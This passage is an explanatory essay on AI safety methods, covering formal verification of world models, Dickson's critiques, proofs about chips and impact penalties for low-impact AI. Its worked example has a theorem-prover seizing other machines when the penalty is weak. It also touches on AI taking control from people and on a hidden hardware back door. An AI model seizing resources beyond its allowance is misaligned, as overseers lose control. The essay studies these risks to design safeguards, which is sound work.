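In the second row, the proof adds almost nothing to running the predictor. The third is the most practical and would have ruled out contaminated valsartan if somebody had included the impurity in the description of the tablet. The last is far out of reach, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect physics wouldn't settle whether a molecule is toxic. Toxicity also depends on the state of human cells, which people have to learn from observation.

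Their answer to an imperfect model is to include its uncertainty in the guarantee. If a model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, and the drug is provably safe according to the model, then the drug should really be safe for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

If the model behind a safety proof has a 1% chance of error each year, the proof has a 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%, chance of holding for 20 years. Guaranteeing that the chance of a violation over that period is below 1 in 1,000 would require a yearly chance of error of about 1 in 20,000. Nobody could honestly claim that level of reliability for a model of how a new molecule causes cancer.

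### Dickson's criticisms and the replies

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that advocates of formal verification badly underestimate such difficulties. He says that proofs are about symbols, and that engineers can't prove a real machine will behave as described. In his example, the engineers of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used formal verification to rule out certain software bugs. They did not prove that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the program.

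About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. If so, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%, which would be well worth having but far from a guarantee of success.

For biology, he points to a 2022 simulation of a very simple cell with two billion atoms, which covered 20 minutes of the cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and 20 years is about 526,000 times as long as 20 minutes. Even if human cells were as simple as that one, simulating a body for 20 years would take about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> times as much work. Researchers would also need to measure the body's starting state. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

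Dickson doesn't expect AI to remove these obstacles in time, because experts have already spent millions of hours on them. A buyer would also have trouble confirming that her machine matches the one in the proof and has no hidden back door or manufacturing defect.

One reply to Dickson is that he attacks a stronger claim than most advocates make. Agustín Martinez Suñe points out in a comment that the 2024 proposal doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero and allows a limit on the probability of harm. Another reader objects to Dickson's discussion of DNA synthesisers, arguing that proving a machine can't make certain known pathogens is a much narrower task than predicting what any DNA sequence would do to a human body. Both replies are fair, but neither helps with a new molecule that isn't on any list.

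Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes these assumptions explicit. They add that an AI could take control from people only if it could plan reliably in the real world, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible.

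This last argument works reasonably well for an AI that has to carry out a complicated plan, but not for a toxic drug, which can harm patients without any person or AI understanding how.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, responds to criticisms by Dickson and by Zac Hatfield-Dodds in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk that the biological proposals require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work.

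A critic in the comments on Ammann's post doubted that useful *sound over-approximations* are feasible. These are models that may include things that can't happen but never leave out anything that can. For example, if biologists can't rule out that a new molecule breaks down into a carcinogen, a sound model has to allow for it, and the molecule fails verification. The verifier would then reject almost every new drug, including the good ones.

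Progress since 2024 has been very uneven. The verifier has improved most, as the Putnam results suggest, because a computer can check an AI's proof and return the result immediately. Nothing gives such quick feedback on a model of how cancer develops, and Dickson's scepticism about biology has held up well so far. In June 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* included guaranteed safety among its research areas, but noted that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct".

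### Proofs about chips

Computer hardware is a much better subject for proofs, because people designed it to follow simple rules. Take the circuit that leaks a password by stopping at the first wrong letter. Let T(p, g) be the number of clock cycles it takes to compare a password p with a guess g. We can forbid the leak by requiring that

T(p, g) = T(q, g)

for all passwords p and q and every guess g. A proof of this covers all 209 billion passwords, which no series of tests could do. An optimiser that had to meet this requirement could still make the circuit faster, but not by stopping early for some passwords.

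However, the proof covers only clock cycles, so it wouldn't rule out a leak through power use or radio waves. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which somebody hides a small capacitor on a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor a little each time it runs, and once the capacitor is full, it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's logic wouldn't reveal this, because the capacitor isn't part of that logic. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware they run on.

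One proposed safeguard is to watch for signs that the world model is wrong and switch to a simpler backup system if any appear. This is sensible for a program that controls a power station but much less useful for a drug, because the first sign may be a tumour in a patient who has taken the tablets for twenty years and can't undo that.

### Penalties for side effects

Instead of specifying every harm, designers could penalise a system for changing the world at all. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose that an AI maximise

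U = u − μR,

where u is its score on the task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ sets how much the impact counts. They measure impact against a world in which the AI never switched on. One version of R compares the probabilities of billions of varied facts in the two cases, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. A system that took over the world would be likely to disturb at least some of them.

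Suppose a theorem-prover has an expected score of 0.80 if it stays on its own computer, with an impact of 0.01, or 0.95 if it seizes other machines, with an impact of 0.50. The value of each option is its score minus μ times its impact. If μ is 1, staying on its own computer is worth 0.79 and seizing machines only 0.45. If μ is 0.1, the values are about 0.80 and 0.90, so it seizes the machines. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a safe μ may be hard to find, because as designers gradually lower it, the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

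The penalty R could also deter useful answers. A good cancer drug would change millions of lives, and if R counts those changes, the AI may print nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest leaving the content of the answer out of the penalty. They compare the world in which the AI printed a certain molecule with one in which a random generator happened to print the same molecule. If the molecule ruins people's livers, it does so in both worlds, so the difference is zero and the AI isn't penalised. They say this method doesn't make the answer itself safe.

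They also describe a way to allow one large effect. Two AI systems each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each works on the assumption that the other is switched off, and therefore expects the laser to miss and its own answer to have very little effect. Both give the right coordinate, and the laser hits. But because neither AI considers what happens after a hit, neither is penalised if a fragment lands on a city.

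*Attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures an action's impact by how it changes what the AI could achieve afterwards. Designers choose a set of other goals, which can be random, and penalise any action that makes the AI more or less able to achieve them than doing nothing would. Seizing a data centre would help with many goals, so the penalty would be large. Printing the formula of a toxic molecule would leave the cancer program about as able to pursue other goals as before, so the penalty would be close to zero.

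Another variant in Armstrong and Levinstein's paper could cover more of an AI's effects. Designers choose an announcement that would signal success, such as that a drug has passed its clinical trials. The AI then compares worlds where it was on with worlds where it was off, assuming people make the announcement in both. It would be penalised if its drug later caused more cancer than other drugs that pass. But it could count only the cancers it could predict, and predicting them would require the same model of human biology that the proof lacked.
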